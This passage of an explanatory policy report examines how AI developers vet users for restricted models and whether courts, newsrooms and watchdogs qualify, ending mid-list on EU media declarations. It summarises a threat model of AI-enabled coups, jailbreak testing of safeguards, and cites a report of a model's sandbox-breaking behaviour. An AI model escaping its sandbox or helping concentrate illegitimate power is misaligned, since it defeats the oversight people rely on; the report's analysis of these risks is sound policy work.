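# Vetting Courts, Journalists and Civil Society for Access to Restricted AI Models, and the Misuse Risk It Adds

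## What accountability institutions need from restricted AI models

A restricted AI model is one that its developer offers only to approved users, or offers to everyone else in a weaker form. The practice spread in 2026, largely because of computer security concerns, since a model that can find software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for criminals. So far the approved users are mainly security teams and biomedical researchers. Courts, news organizations and watchdog groups have a different claim to access. They are accountability institutions, meaning that their work includes checking powerful organizations, which now include the companies that build AI and the governments that use it.

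Suppose a developer offers one model with two levels of safeguards, which are the refusal training, classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests) and account rules that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. The public gets the model with all of them, and approved users get it with some removed. A court, a newsroom and a watchdog group each ask for the version with fewer safeguards. The developer is the gatekeeper, the party that can grant, refuse or withdraw access, and must decide how to respond.

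Anthropic already sells a model with restricted access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is for all users, while Mythos is for organizations that apply to use it in cybersecurity or biomedical research. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable blocks penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system), writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and most biology research. Other Claude models answer those requests instead. Judges and reporters don't do this work for a living, which raises the question of what they would want Mythos for.

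### Five kinds of access

People use the word "access" for at least five arrangements, which differ in cost and danger.

Subsidized use means that somebody else pays for an institution to use models that anyone can buy. It adds no new capability, but the bills can be large. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At roughly 500 tokens a page, processing a leak of ten million pages once would cost about $40,000, not including the model's output.

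Early use means use before public release. Parts of the US government will have frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Fortune (2026) described reported terms for such a 30-day review, including high-security environments for the submitted models, detailed access logs, and limits on use by the developer's own employees.

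The three letters ask for use with reduced safeguards, or less-restricted access. The user works with the model on approved tasks and gets fewer refusals.

Inspection means examining the model itself or documents about it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time. With black-box access to the model, the evaluator sends prompts and reads answers. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave each word. White-box access shows all the internals and lets the evaluator retrain the model. The information can include training data, internal test results and details of the safeguards.

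Access to the logs means being able to read what other people asked a model to do and what it produced, without running the model. The logs' usefulness depends on whose they are, and a watchdog would be most interested in those of a president's office or a company's executives.

### The argument from concentrated power

The most developed case for giving journalists and civil-society groups access to powerful AI starts from a worry about coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, concerns systems that outperform top human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and hacking. Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed helpers, who can refuse, but AI systems could replace them.

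That would matter less if everyone had the same systems, since rivals could use theirs to keep the plotters in check. Forethought expects access to narrow instead, because rising costs reduce the number of developers and a government may merge the remaining ones into a single project. Within each project, safety rules limit who may use the most dangerous capabilities, but executives can demand exemptions by citing productivity, and a head of state can do so by citing national security. A rule that keeps outsiders from misusing a model can therefore leave it available to the people best placed to abuse it. A leader with a monopoly on superhuman advice could win elections by large margins, target propaganda precisely, and find legal loopholes in constitutional safeguards.

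From this Forethought derives an order of preference for general intellectual labor and strategy, the abilities that would automate the work of civil servants, lawyers, lobbyists and campaign managers. Developers should make these capabilities public wherever possible. If they do not, several independent "trusted actors" should get the same level of access as the head of state and the project's executives. Failing that, the trusted actors should at least be able to monitor how others use the capability, from saved logs and transcripts. Forethought suggests these candidates:

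- the AI project's board
- a large number of its employees
- auditors, regulators and evaluators
- members of the executive and the legislature, from more than one party
- officials of trusted foreign governments and international organizations
- journalists, civil-society groups and academics

Parity with a head of state is a demanding standard. Forethought points out that sharing a model does not end the monopoly if the computing power needed for its best results stays concentrated. A newsroom that had access to the model but couldn't afford that computing power would therefore not have parity.

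The scheme also gives journalists fairly low priority. Forethought says in an appendix of candidate rules that the trusted actors "could include" them, but it expresses "significant uncertainty" about those rules. When the main text discusses who should share strategic capabilities that are too risky to publish, it lists employees, board members, auditors, politicians of all parties and foreign governments, but not the press. Neither list includes courts. Elsewhere, Forethought gives courts a role in overseeing any centralized government AI project, and in its later essay on government deployment it argues that judges need training and custom tools to oversee anything.

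Forethought is much more cautious about hacking skills. It recommends that developers share them at first only with the people who secure critical systems, especially inside AI projects and the military. Developers would share them more widely after defenders have patched the most important systems, partly to protect more systems and partly to end the small group's monopoly. Because searching for flaws to repair looks much like searching for flaws to exploit, Forethought wants several people, with AI assistance, to watch the early work closely. It includes organizations that oversee AI developers among those to protect early, and a watchdog group might claim to be one. That would be a reason for someone to scan the group's servers, but it would not by itself justify giving the group access to the hacking skills. Pogorelec notes that business customers outside the verification program can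 have Mythos 5.2 check their code through a separate scanning service.

The coup argument mainly supports giving courts, journalists and civil society access to unreleased models and to the logs of powerful users. It gives less support for access to what is withheld from the models now on sale. Anthropic withholds hacking and biology capabilities from the public, and Forethought would release hacking slowly. The public version already includes legal analysis and political strategy, which Forethought would share widely. A newsroom that wants Mythos therefore needs a better reason, based on its actual work.

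### Four tasks

| Task | Is a public model enough? | What else the institution needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing leaked documents | Usually | Money for large volumes, and protection for sources |
| Analyzing spyware on a reporter's phone | In part; safeguards may interrupt the work | Use with reduced safeguards, by a trained analyst |
| Checking a company's claim about a dangerous capability | Only for some claims about the safeguards | Inspection: the model without safeguards, internal test results, several weeks |
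| Assessing AI evidence in court | For background understanding | Inspection of the exact version and settings, and logs of the disputed use |

Analyzing leaked documents mostly requires careful reading, which public models do well. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported substantial gains in document-based reasoning and in interpreting charts and tables on a finance benchmark, and said the model kept its focus across millions of tokens. A leaked archive is messier than a finance test, and reporters don't know in advance what story it contains. Still, the work requires little knowledge of hacking or biology, though files from a spyware vendor or virus laboratory could trigger the model's classifiers. Protecting sources is the bigger problem for newsrooms. Anthropic introduced 30-day storage of all traffic on both Fable and Mythos, so switching to the less filtered Mythos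 would not help a reporter worried about exposing a source.

Analyzing spyware may require restricted access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page from October 2026, says the company's public models can still review code, triage security alerts and find weaknesses in the user's own software, but its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. An analyst examining spyware from a reporter's phone could therefore lose the model halfway through. Malware analysis falls in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, which individual researchers may join. Rebuilding the attack to learn how the spyware got in could require exploit development, which belongs to a higher tier for organizations only. A newspaper may not qualify in its own name, because Anthropic warns that organizations whose main business is not defense may be ineligible. For most newsrooms, the sensible course is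 probably to send the phone to a specialist who does qualify.

Companies may make two kinds of claims about dangerous capabilities, and each needs a different test. If a company claims that its safeguards hold, outsiders can test them on the public version of the model. Anthropic invited outsiders to do this with Fable 5 and reported that an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across the board) in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. If a company claims that the underlying model is too dangerous to release or too weak to worry about, testing the public version isn't enough. When that version fails to write an exploit, the tester can't tell whether it was unable to or refused. Charnock and colleagues give this as a reason why evaluators cannot rely on commercially available models.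 They describe testing versions without refusal training, testing with the classifiers switched off, and, for higher confidence, using grey-box and white-box methods that can reveal abilities prompting misses.

This kind of check depends as much on documents and time as on access to the model. A developer that publishes only results obtained with safeguards on can make a system look safer than it would be after a jailbreak, and internal test reports would show the difference. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. A watchdog group that received only Mythos would be poorly equipped to contradict the company, and few such groups employ people who could do the rest of the checking.

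A court has the narrower task of deciding whether to believe a particular output. Suppose one side offers a model's summary of a million messages, and the other side says the model invented part of it. The judge needs to know which version ran, with what instructions and settings, and an expert must be able to run it again. Testing a newer or less restricted model would not show how the original one behaved. Charnock and colleagues stress that independent replication needs stable access to the same model even after the developer has replaced it. The same applies to litigation, because the trial may come years after the output. Reduced safeguards matter only if the dispute is about what the model could do without them, such as whether it could have written the code used in a break-in.

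### Whether public models are enough

A developer could read the table and refuse the requests in all three letters. Anthropic reported early data in which more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the safeguards, and said that in those sessions the public model performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The gap between the public and restricted models has since narrowed. According to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests in early testing than the version before it, with a drop of about 60 percent in cybersecurity and 40 percent in biology, and Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. If blocks keep declining, some of the need for restricted models will disappear without any vetting.

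The objection holds for document work and legal research. It is weaker for the other tasks, because the 95 percent is an average over everyone who uses the model, and most of them never ask about malware. Much of a spyware analyst's work will fall in the remaining 5 percent. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, predicts that outside evaluators will need greater access as models become more sophisticated.

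A better public model also doesn't help anyone find out how a government uses its own. In its essay on government deployment, Forethought proposes that agencies keep comprehensive logs of their AI use, that the law treat these logs as federal records, and that software flag suspicious behavior to oversight bodies such as congressional committees or the court that supervises foreign-intelligence surveillance. Civil-society groups could then request the logs under freedom-of-information law. But government contracts often require that the AI company store no data, so there may be no logs to request unless the agency keeps its own.

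Early use is the hardest of the five to justify for a newsroom, because a reporter can usually wait 30 days. The case would be stronger if officials or executives kept a much better model to themselves for many months, but even then a reporter would learn more about what they did with it from the logs than from using the model.

### Added misuse and chosen overseers

Institutions, or experts acting for them, therefore need dangerous forms of access only for malware and exploit analysis, tests of underlying capability, and court disputes that depend on either. Each new recipient adds some risk of misuse, meaning harmful use of a model by an approved user or an intruder. The harm can also come through leakage, when restricted access or its outputs reach people whom nobody approved, or impersonation, when someone poses as an eligible person or institution to get in. Charnock and colleagues describe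 a malicious evaluator who uses a model without refusals to help with a cyberattack. They also note that an honest evaluator's notes on how to bypass a classifier would be useful to whoever stole them. They think leaks are unlikely and the risks manageable with technical, legal and physical controls, but they have professional evaluators in mind, and their assessment does not extend to a five-person newsroom with a shared password.

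Refusing access also carries a risk, because it lets AI companies choose who oversees them. A company that admits reporters one by one can favor the friendly ones, and it keeps power over them afterwards. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw a grant". News organizations have some experience of depending on technology companies in this way. Researchers writing in the Columbia Journalism Review found that these companies' financial support for newsrooms had been sporadic and conditional. Civil-society groups noticed early the wider problem of companies deciding who gets access. Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) raised it in April, when OpenAI limited a life-sciences model to users it called trusted.

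Letting the state choose who gets access does not solve the problem. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays a CNBC report that the Trump administration now dictates which organizations may use frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though the White House calls participation voluntary. If this arrangement covered newsrooms, a reporter investigating the administration would need its consent to use the models. Any gatekeeper can also defend a refusal on safety grounds, whatever the motive, because an applicant without access cannot misuse the model.

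## How identity checks and access tiers work

AI companies wrote the rules for restricted models with computer security in mind, and most of the theory behind them comes from the same field. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), Shaun Ee, Jam Kraprayoon and colleagues coined the term "differential access" for shaping who can use a model's hacking capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. They were responding to developers who based access decisions mainly on what criminals might do with a capability. Refusing everyone also does harm, because attackers may steal a model, build their own or use an open one slightly less capable than the best, while the people who protect hospitals and water companies go without.

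### Matching capabilities to users

Differential access covers three approaches. Under "promote access", the developer releases a capability widely and may offer defenders money or early use to get them to adopt it. Under "manage access", the developer sorts users into tiers and checks them before they reach the higher ones. Under "deny by default", only a few selected defenders get access, and in the most extreme version only the developer and governments do. The report reserves this approach for the worst cases, such as a system that would give a small criminal group the hacking skills of a nation-state.

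To choose an approach, the developer first scores the model. *Asymmetry by Design* borrows a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (no skill) through 3 (a practitioner with three to ten years in the field) to 6 (a well-resourced state). The developer scores each area of skill separately and uses the highest score as the model's level. Safeguards can lower the effective level, but software that other people build around the model can raise it again, sometimes cheaply.

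Then the developer assesses possible users on maturity, which is how securely and competently they can use the capability, and criticality, which is how much others depend on them. The report gives no formula for combining the two, but it includes a sample scheme. A company that makes a phone's operating system gets the full model with minimal safeguards. A startup or an independent security researcher gets a version that will write a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates a flaw, but won't plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary safeguards.

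A newspaper would probably fall into the last group, because few other organizations' computers depend on its security and its own security may be poor. Neither measure gives any credit for checking powerful organizations. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) later acknowledged part of this problem in *Beyond Glasswing*. They still think managed access is useful because it gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers find them, but they say it also makes developers' claims hard to verify, such as Anthropic's suggestion of how large an advance Mythos was. Restricting a model therefore creates work for outside checkers, but the usual admission criteria exclude them.

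### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the best-documented scheme of this kind. Vetted users can apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks on security work. All three tiers include access to Mythos, but they differ in which requests are allowed.

An organization applies once, through an owner or administrator of the account it will use. It gives its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work, and attests that it has certain security controls. The person applying must show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects scans, digital driver's licenses and employee badges, so it would not accept a press card from an employer. A good forgery of a government ID might still pass. Persona, an identity-checking company, collects and holds the ID and selfie.

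For the lowest tier, Defense Access, that is nearly all. Red Team Access, named after the teams that play the attacker in security exercises, requires evidence that depends on the applicant:

- A security firm needs one credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalog of software flaws.
- A smaller firm without such a credential must have been registered for at least a year. It also needs public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months.
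- An in-house team needs proof of its organization's security program, such as an outside audit or a bug bounty that has paid for at least a year. It also names its leader, shows certificates or past work, and confirms that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance.

Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access, the top tier.

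| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming and ranking flaws | Authorized penetration tests, exploit development, building attack tools | Authorized attack tests on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
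| Approved users | No default cap; an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security requirements | Multi-factor sign-in; API keys replaced every seven days. From December 15, 2026: phishing-resistant sign-in and no long-lived keys | Phishing-resistant sign-in, seven-day keys, company-domain accounts, organization-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
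| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

An API key is a secret code that lets a program use the model without a person signing in. Multi-factor sign-in requires more than a password, and it resists phishing if a fake website cannot capture what the user enters. Single sign-on lets staff reach all their tools through one login that their employer controls.

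While an organization waits for a decision on a higher tier, it can use a lower one it qualifies for. A refused applicant may reapply after seven days. For most organizations, access begins only after approval, when an administrator assigns it to a workspace (a separate area of the account) or to a staff role. In the upper two tiers, only members of the team named in the application may have access. Every administrator of a developer account counts toward the cap, and if the organization exceeds it, all its workspaces lose access until the number comes down.

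Anthropic can enforce some of these rules itself because its own software counts the users and checks the keys. For others, such as background checks and control of devices, the published procedure relies on the organization's attestation. An applicant that lied about its laptops would risk losing access, but the lie might not be caught when it applied.

Approved users still face many limits. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent. It also requires data retention to look for misuse. For Mythos, prompts and outputs are stored for 30 days, which worries reporters with sources to protect. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, some organizations with an existing exemption can keep it,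 and the company plans a system that would let eligible organizations hold the data on their own infrastructure.

Anthropic alone decides whether a user's activity violates its policies and justifies narrowing or withdrawing access. An October version of its rules also lists grounds for refusing an organization. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or force the organization to hand over access, and it is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

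None of this changes the biology safeguards, which belong to the separate Life Sciences Verification Program. It began in August 2026, when Anthropic said it was working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for life-sciences professionals and had enrolled the first participants. Researchers can now apply through it for access to Mythos 5.2. The program's stated purpose is research and development, which does not obviously include a reporter checking a company's claims about bioweapons.

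### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of a group of security products called Daybreak. It has two tiers above ordinary use. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue to most security teams for work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorized security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, and normally only business and enterprise organizations can get it. One specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires approval in addition to Red access.

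The tier also determines which models have relaxed safeguards. A user with Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and several earlier models, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. At Anthropic, by contrast, even an individual with Defense Access can use the latest Mythos.

Individuals must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI checks a government ID, runs know-your-customer checks (identity verification modeled on banking rules) and looks at signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Persona handles the process here too. OpenAI then weighs the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion resembles criticality in the differential-access scheme, and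 it could help a lab that studies spyware more than a newsroom.

Individual users also need a physical security key, a small device that proves the user's identity at sign-in and keeps its secret code inside. New applicants must have one before they can start the identity check, and existing users have until October 1, 2026, according to OpenAI's current troubleshooting page. Earlier sources gave different dates. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) set June 1 as the start of a weaker requirement, which a passkey stored in software would meet. Biometric Update later gave September 1 as the start of the hardware requirement, and Yubico (2026), which makes such keys, announced that day that it had taken effect.

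The key works with a setting called Advanced Account Security, which turns off passwords and stops OpenAI's support staff from resetting an account. The setting excludes accounts that an employer manages, so a reporter with a company ChatGPT account would have to apply through the newspaper or use a personal account. When announcing the setting, OpenAI named journalists among the people at particular risk of attack, but it did not offer them less-restricted models.

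A user who turns the setting off or no longer has a qualifying key can lose approval and must repeat the identity check. Support staff cannot override a refusal or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also found a technical error in its verification. It removed access from the affected individual Blue users, apologized and told them to reapply.

OpenAI's *Be om Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Norwegian edition of its application form, sets further terms for businesses. A business may give access only to its own staff who need it, and it breaches the contract if it provides misleading information or fails to report changes. OpenAI may suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund. The business must also cover OpenAI's costs if third parties sue over use that breaks the terms, and the usual limits on the business's liability do not apply. A technology company can insure itself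 against those costs, but one stolen key could lead to claims that ruin a small nonprofit.

### What each control stops

Most of these controls guard against stolen credentials. If someone copies an API key from a lab's server and the key expires within seven days, they can use it for a week at most. If the lab has stopped using long-lived keys, there may be nothing useful to copy. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so the thief would also have to work from inside the lab's network. A physical key protects the user's own login, because a fake sign-in page cannot capture a code that never leaves the device.

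Managed devices help if the thief targets a laptop. The organization can keep the laptop's software up to date, detect malware and lock it remotely, which it can't do with a freelancer's home computer. Controls on outgoing traffic limit where the machine can connect. This makes it harder to smuggle results out and can prevent an AI agent that was given the wrong address from attacking a stranger's server.

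Seat caps limit how many people in an organization can use the model. Each extra user might be careless, take a bribe or fall for a trick, and an organization can find out who made a suspicious request much more easily with 25 users than with 2,500. The cap does little if the organization chooses one of those 25 badly, so the upper tiers also have background checks.

Internal-use rules keep approved users from reselling access to the model. Without them, a company could pass the vetting and then offer the model through a chat window to anyone willing to pay. Both companies prohibit this, although Anthropic will separately approve some services and products for customers.

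Rate limits restrict how much anyone can do in a given time. They would slow a thief who wanted to scan thousands of targets before the owner noticed, but they do little against someone who needs a single working exploit. The limits Anthropic publishes for Mythos are commercial. Max plan subscribers can use up to half their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable combined, and can then pay for more.

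None of these controls stop an approved user from typing a harmful request on an approved laptop. In that case, the company can rely only on the remaining safeguards and its monitoring.

### Three applications

#### A spyware lab

A nonprofit with eight employees that examines reporters' phones for spyware could apply for Defense Access, which covers malware analysis and incident response. Anthropic accepts nonprofits as organizations. The nonprofit would need its registration details, someone with an ID, and multi-factor sign-in, which must be phishing-resistant from mid-December. Anthropic aims to answer in two days.

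By default, approval covers security work on the lab's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as searching for security flaws independently rather than for a client. Examining a reporter's phone at the reporter's request looks like client work, even if nobody pays. If so, the lab would need a second approval for external use, which takes about another week.

Approval to rebuild the attack is harder to get, because exploit development requires Red Team Access, which Anthropic intends for firms and teams whose core work is offensive security. The lab's best evidence would be a recent CVE credit, which it may have if it has caught spyware using an unknown flaw and reported the flaw to the phone's maker. If Anthropic treats the lab as a security firm, that one credit could be enough. Otherwise the lab must meet the rules for smaller firms, which require two certified testers, and these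 may be hard to find on a staff of eight. Anthropic accepts a redacted test report in place of a client reference, so the lab's clients could stay anonymous. The lab also has to provide the controlled devices and background checks.

An applicant's location may matter as much as its paperwork. Anthropic considers the risk that someone could force an organization to hand over its access, and that risk is probably highest in countries whose governments put spyware on reporters' phones. A lab in one of these countries could be refused access because of its government, even though that government's spyware is the reason the lab's work is needed.

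At OpenAI, Blue fits the forensic work. The rules allow analysis of devices that the user is "explicitly authorized to test or analyze", so the phone owner's written consent should be enough if only the lab's staff use the model. But OpenAI also bans customer-facing workflows, so a lab that accepts phones from the public would be wise to check with OpenAI first.

#### A newsroom testing a company's claim

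Suppose a newspaper wants to find out whether Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic says. Its IT security staff might get Defense Access to protect the newspaper's network. That approval wouldn't extend to the reporters' project, and Defense Access doesn't cover writing exploits anyway.

A large publisher might have some of the evidence needed for Red Team Access, such as the cybersecurity section of an annual report. But it would also need a real team of attack testers, and only that team, not the reporters, could use the model. Even with this access, a test could still fail because the model refused, since Anthropic warns that some permitted work will still be refused or blocked.

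The ban on stated malicious intent also prohibits, in every tier, an obvious way to test a model, which is to pose as a criminal and see what it does. Reporters have long worked undercover, but applying for access under a false description of their work would be a material breach of contract under OpenAI's terms.

A technically skilled freelancer who also hunts for bugs has a better chance than the newspaper, since individual researchers qualify for Defense Access with an ID and a description of their work. But the freelancer would get in because of the bug-hunting and would have to stay within the tier's permitted tasks. Neither company publishes a suitable route for the test the newspaper has in mind. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that later expansions of the company's earlier program for critical software would give priority to "safety testers", among others.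 The three tiers that have since replaced that program have no such category.

#### A court's expert

Finally, suppose a judge appoints a computer scientist to advise on whether a model could have written the code used in a break-in. The expert can apply as an individual for Defense Access, which is enough to analyze the code. To test whether the model can produce similar code, the expert needs access that permits exploit development, which Anthropic offers only to organizations. OpenAI's Red tier is also limited to organizations, with occasional exceptions.

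An expert employed by an accredited testing firm could work under the firm's Red Team Access. The firm would still need approval for external use, and Anthropic would have to agree that answering a judge's question counts as security work for a customer. The expert could offer a court order as proof of authority, but Anthropic's list of evidence does not include court orders.

The court itself could try to apply, since both companies accept government bodies. OpenAI's government version covers defensive work for an approved government mission or environment. That might include protecting the court's own network, but weighing evidence is a different activity.

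Even an approved expert may not be able to get access to the right model. Anthropic's new tiers start with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so they exclude Opus 4.7, which the program used to cover. OpenAI will remove the specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027, and until then only customers with existing approval can use it. A trial about a break-in from early 2026 could easily start after that date. The expert would then need a special arrangement with the developer, which might be a party to the case.

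### Results without direct access

Anthropic's rules include a category, the managed service, that could solve some of these problems. An approved organization's staff use the model to do security work for a customer, who receives only finished results that the staff have reviewed and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the company prefers such arrangements because the risk is greatest when a user has direct access and can try to steer the model toward harm. A user who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so. *Asymmetry by Design* describes a similar scheme for the most dangerous systems, in which a few operators run simulated attacks for everyone else.

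This suits spyware cases well. One approved lab could serve dozens of newsrooms, which would send in phones and receive reports. The newsrooms would need no identity checks, security keys or managed laptops, and still only eight people could prompt the model. The lab must explain how the service runs and name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. It must also wait for approval before taking customers, because Anthropic can expel members that start early.

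The arrangement has drawbacks for the newsrooms. They would depend on the lab's capacity and on its staying in good standing with Anthropic, and Anthropic could store material from their phones unless the lab has an exemption from data retention. They would also have less choice of supplier, because OpenAI does not allow Daybreak to serve outside customers and refers companies that want to do this to a separate partner program.

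Managed services work less well for testing a company's claims. A security firm might agree to test Mythos for a newspaper, if Anthropic approved a service for that purpose. The newspaper could print the firm's conclusion but would not receive the transcripts, and readers would have to trust a firm whose access depends on the company whose claims it was testing.

The same rule could make the results nearly useless in court. The other side's lawyers will want to know exactly what the expert asked, what the model answered and how many attempts it took, and a reviewed summary leaves all of that out. Anthropic's published rules for managed services have no exception that lets a court and the parties see the raw output, though it could add one.

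## Who counts as a journalist, a civil-society organization or a court

A developer that wanted to give newsrooms, watchdog groups and courts access to a restricted model would first have to decide who belongs to each group. Judges and legislators have worked for decades on who counts as a journalist, mostly because of source confidentiality, the legal protection that lets journalists refuse to reveal their sources. When a witness claims that protection in court, someone has to decide whether the witness is a journalist.

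Journalists can be defined by their status, such as having an employer, an income from reporting or a press card, or by their function, which is usually gathering information in order to publish it. A clerk can check status in minutes, but a status definition excludes people who do the same work without the job. A functional definition includes them, but someone has to read and judge what they have published.

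### Journalists in American law

In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of a Louisville newspaper reporter who had watched people turn marijuana into hashish, written about it, and refused to name them to a grand jury. Kentucky had a shield law, a statute that protects reporters' sources. It applied to people employed by or otherwise connected with a newspaper or station, and covered information that the outlet had published or broadcast. The state's courts ruled that it did not cover crimes a reporter had seen for himself, so he relied on the First Amendment instead.

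The justices found no such privilege there. One of their reasons was that judges would eventually have to define which newsmen qualified, when press freedom belongs to "the lonely pamphleteer who uses carbon paper or a mimeograph" as much as to a large publisher. They noted that lecturers, pollsters, novelists and academic researchers also inform the public. The Court could leave the class undefined because it granted no privilege. It left Congress and the states free to create one, and whoever did so would have to define who qualified.

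Lower federal courts recognized a limited privilege anyway. In *Von Bulow v. Von Bulow*, Judge Timbers (1987) had to decide whether Andrea Reynolds could claim it. A jury had acquitted her companion, Claus von Bulow, of trying to murder his wife, and the wife's children were now suing him. They wanted the manuscript of a book Reynolds was writing, her notes on the trial, and reports on them that she had commissioned from investigators. Reynolds had never published anything under her own name, but she produced a 1979 press card from Polish Radio and Television and said the New York Post had issued her a press pass.

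Reynolds's press card didn't help her. Timbers held that the person must have intended to inform the public when the information-gathering began, and Reynolds had ordered the reports to help von Bulow and for her "own peace of mind". Experience as a journalist could be evidence of that intent, but a complete novice could also qualify. This almost purely functional definition suits a court better than an AI company, because a judge reviews work already done, while a company must judge an applicant's intentions before the work starts.

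State legislatures have drawn the line in different places. New York's shield law is of the status type and covers professional journalists and newscasters, meaning people who do the work for gain or livelihood. In a 1979 case that Timbers discusses, a New York court refused to protect a book's author because he was not a professional journalist under the statute. New Jersey's law is closer to the functional type, but it also requires the person to have a connection to "news media", which the statute defines as newspapers, magazines, broadcasters and other "similar" means of spreading news.

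Chief Justice Rabner (2011), in *Too Much Media, LLC, et al. v. Shellee Hale*, explained how New Jersey's shield law applies to people who publish online. Hale said she was investigating crime in the online pornography business. She had attended six trade shows, interviewed people and planned a news site that never fully launched. She posted her accusations against a software company on an industry message board, and the company sued her for defamation and sought her sources. Rabner compared the board to a pamphlet of unscreened letters to the editor. He ruled that posting there did not connect her to news media and that her intent to inform the public was not enough by itself.

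The court also removed several requirements, imposed by a lower court, that made it harder for amateurs to qualify. Under the New Jersey law, a claimant needs no credentials, doesn't have to take notes or disclose conflicts of interest, and may be a single blogger. The claimant must show that they have a connection to news media, that their purpose was to gather or spread news, and that the material came from professional newsgathering. For a reporter with ties to traditional media, a signed statement will often be enough. A self-appointed journalist with little track record will probably need a hearing.

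Judge Cassidy (2013) held such a hearing in *In re January 11, 2013 Subpoena by the Grand Jury* for Tina Renna, who ran a blog for a nonprofit watchdog association in Union County, New Jersey. Renna had written that she knew of about sixteen county employees who used county generators at home after Hurricane Sandy, and the prosecutor wanted the names. The state's lawyers argued that she was not a journalist. She swore at public meetings, had plagiarized once, sat on a local Republican committee, and called herself a "citizen activist". But she had posted about once a week since 2005, worked ten to twenty hours a week on the blog, filed records requests, and covered county meetings that local papers had stopped covering in depth. Cassidy ruled for her, writing that "Being a reporter and citizen watchdog are not mutually exclusive," though she would probably have lost in New York because she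 was an unpaid blogger.

The hearing took two days for one blogger, as long as Anthropic aims to take over a whole application for Defense Access.

Congress has considered a definition without New Jersey's condition about the medium. The U.S. Senate's *Protect Reporters from Exploitative State Spying Act*, or PRESS Act, would limit the federal government's power to make journalists reveal their sources. It defines a "covered journalist" as a person who regularly gathers, writes, edits, investigates or publishes news or information. The material must concern events or other matters of public interest, according to the part of the definition quoted in The Fulcrum. The RCFP, a legal-defense group for reporters, praised the definition as broad and functional. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump administration targets yet another journalist's sources* notes that it would cover freelancers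 and alternative outlets of any political leaning. The House passed the bill unanimously in 2024, but the Senate did not.

This definition excludes people mainly through the word "regularly". That word rules out the novice whom Timbers would have protected, and it would have made it harder for Hale to qualify. The definition has no condition about who owns or directs the publication, so an employee of a government propaganda channel could meet it. That may be acceptable in a shield law, where including the wrong person means a court loses some evidence, but an AI company that includes the wrong person gives that person a capability.

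### Self-declaration under the European Media Freedom Act

The European Union has a scheme closer to what AI companies would need, because private companies run it and thousands of outlets can apply. Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, covers online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Before such a platform removes a recognized outlet's post for breaking the platform's own rules, it must tell the outlet why and give it 24 hours to reply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)* (2026).

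The outlet gets this treatment by declaring that it meets the criteria. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) go through them. The outlet declares that it:

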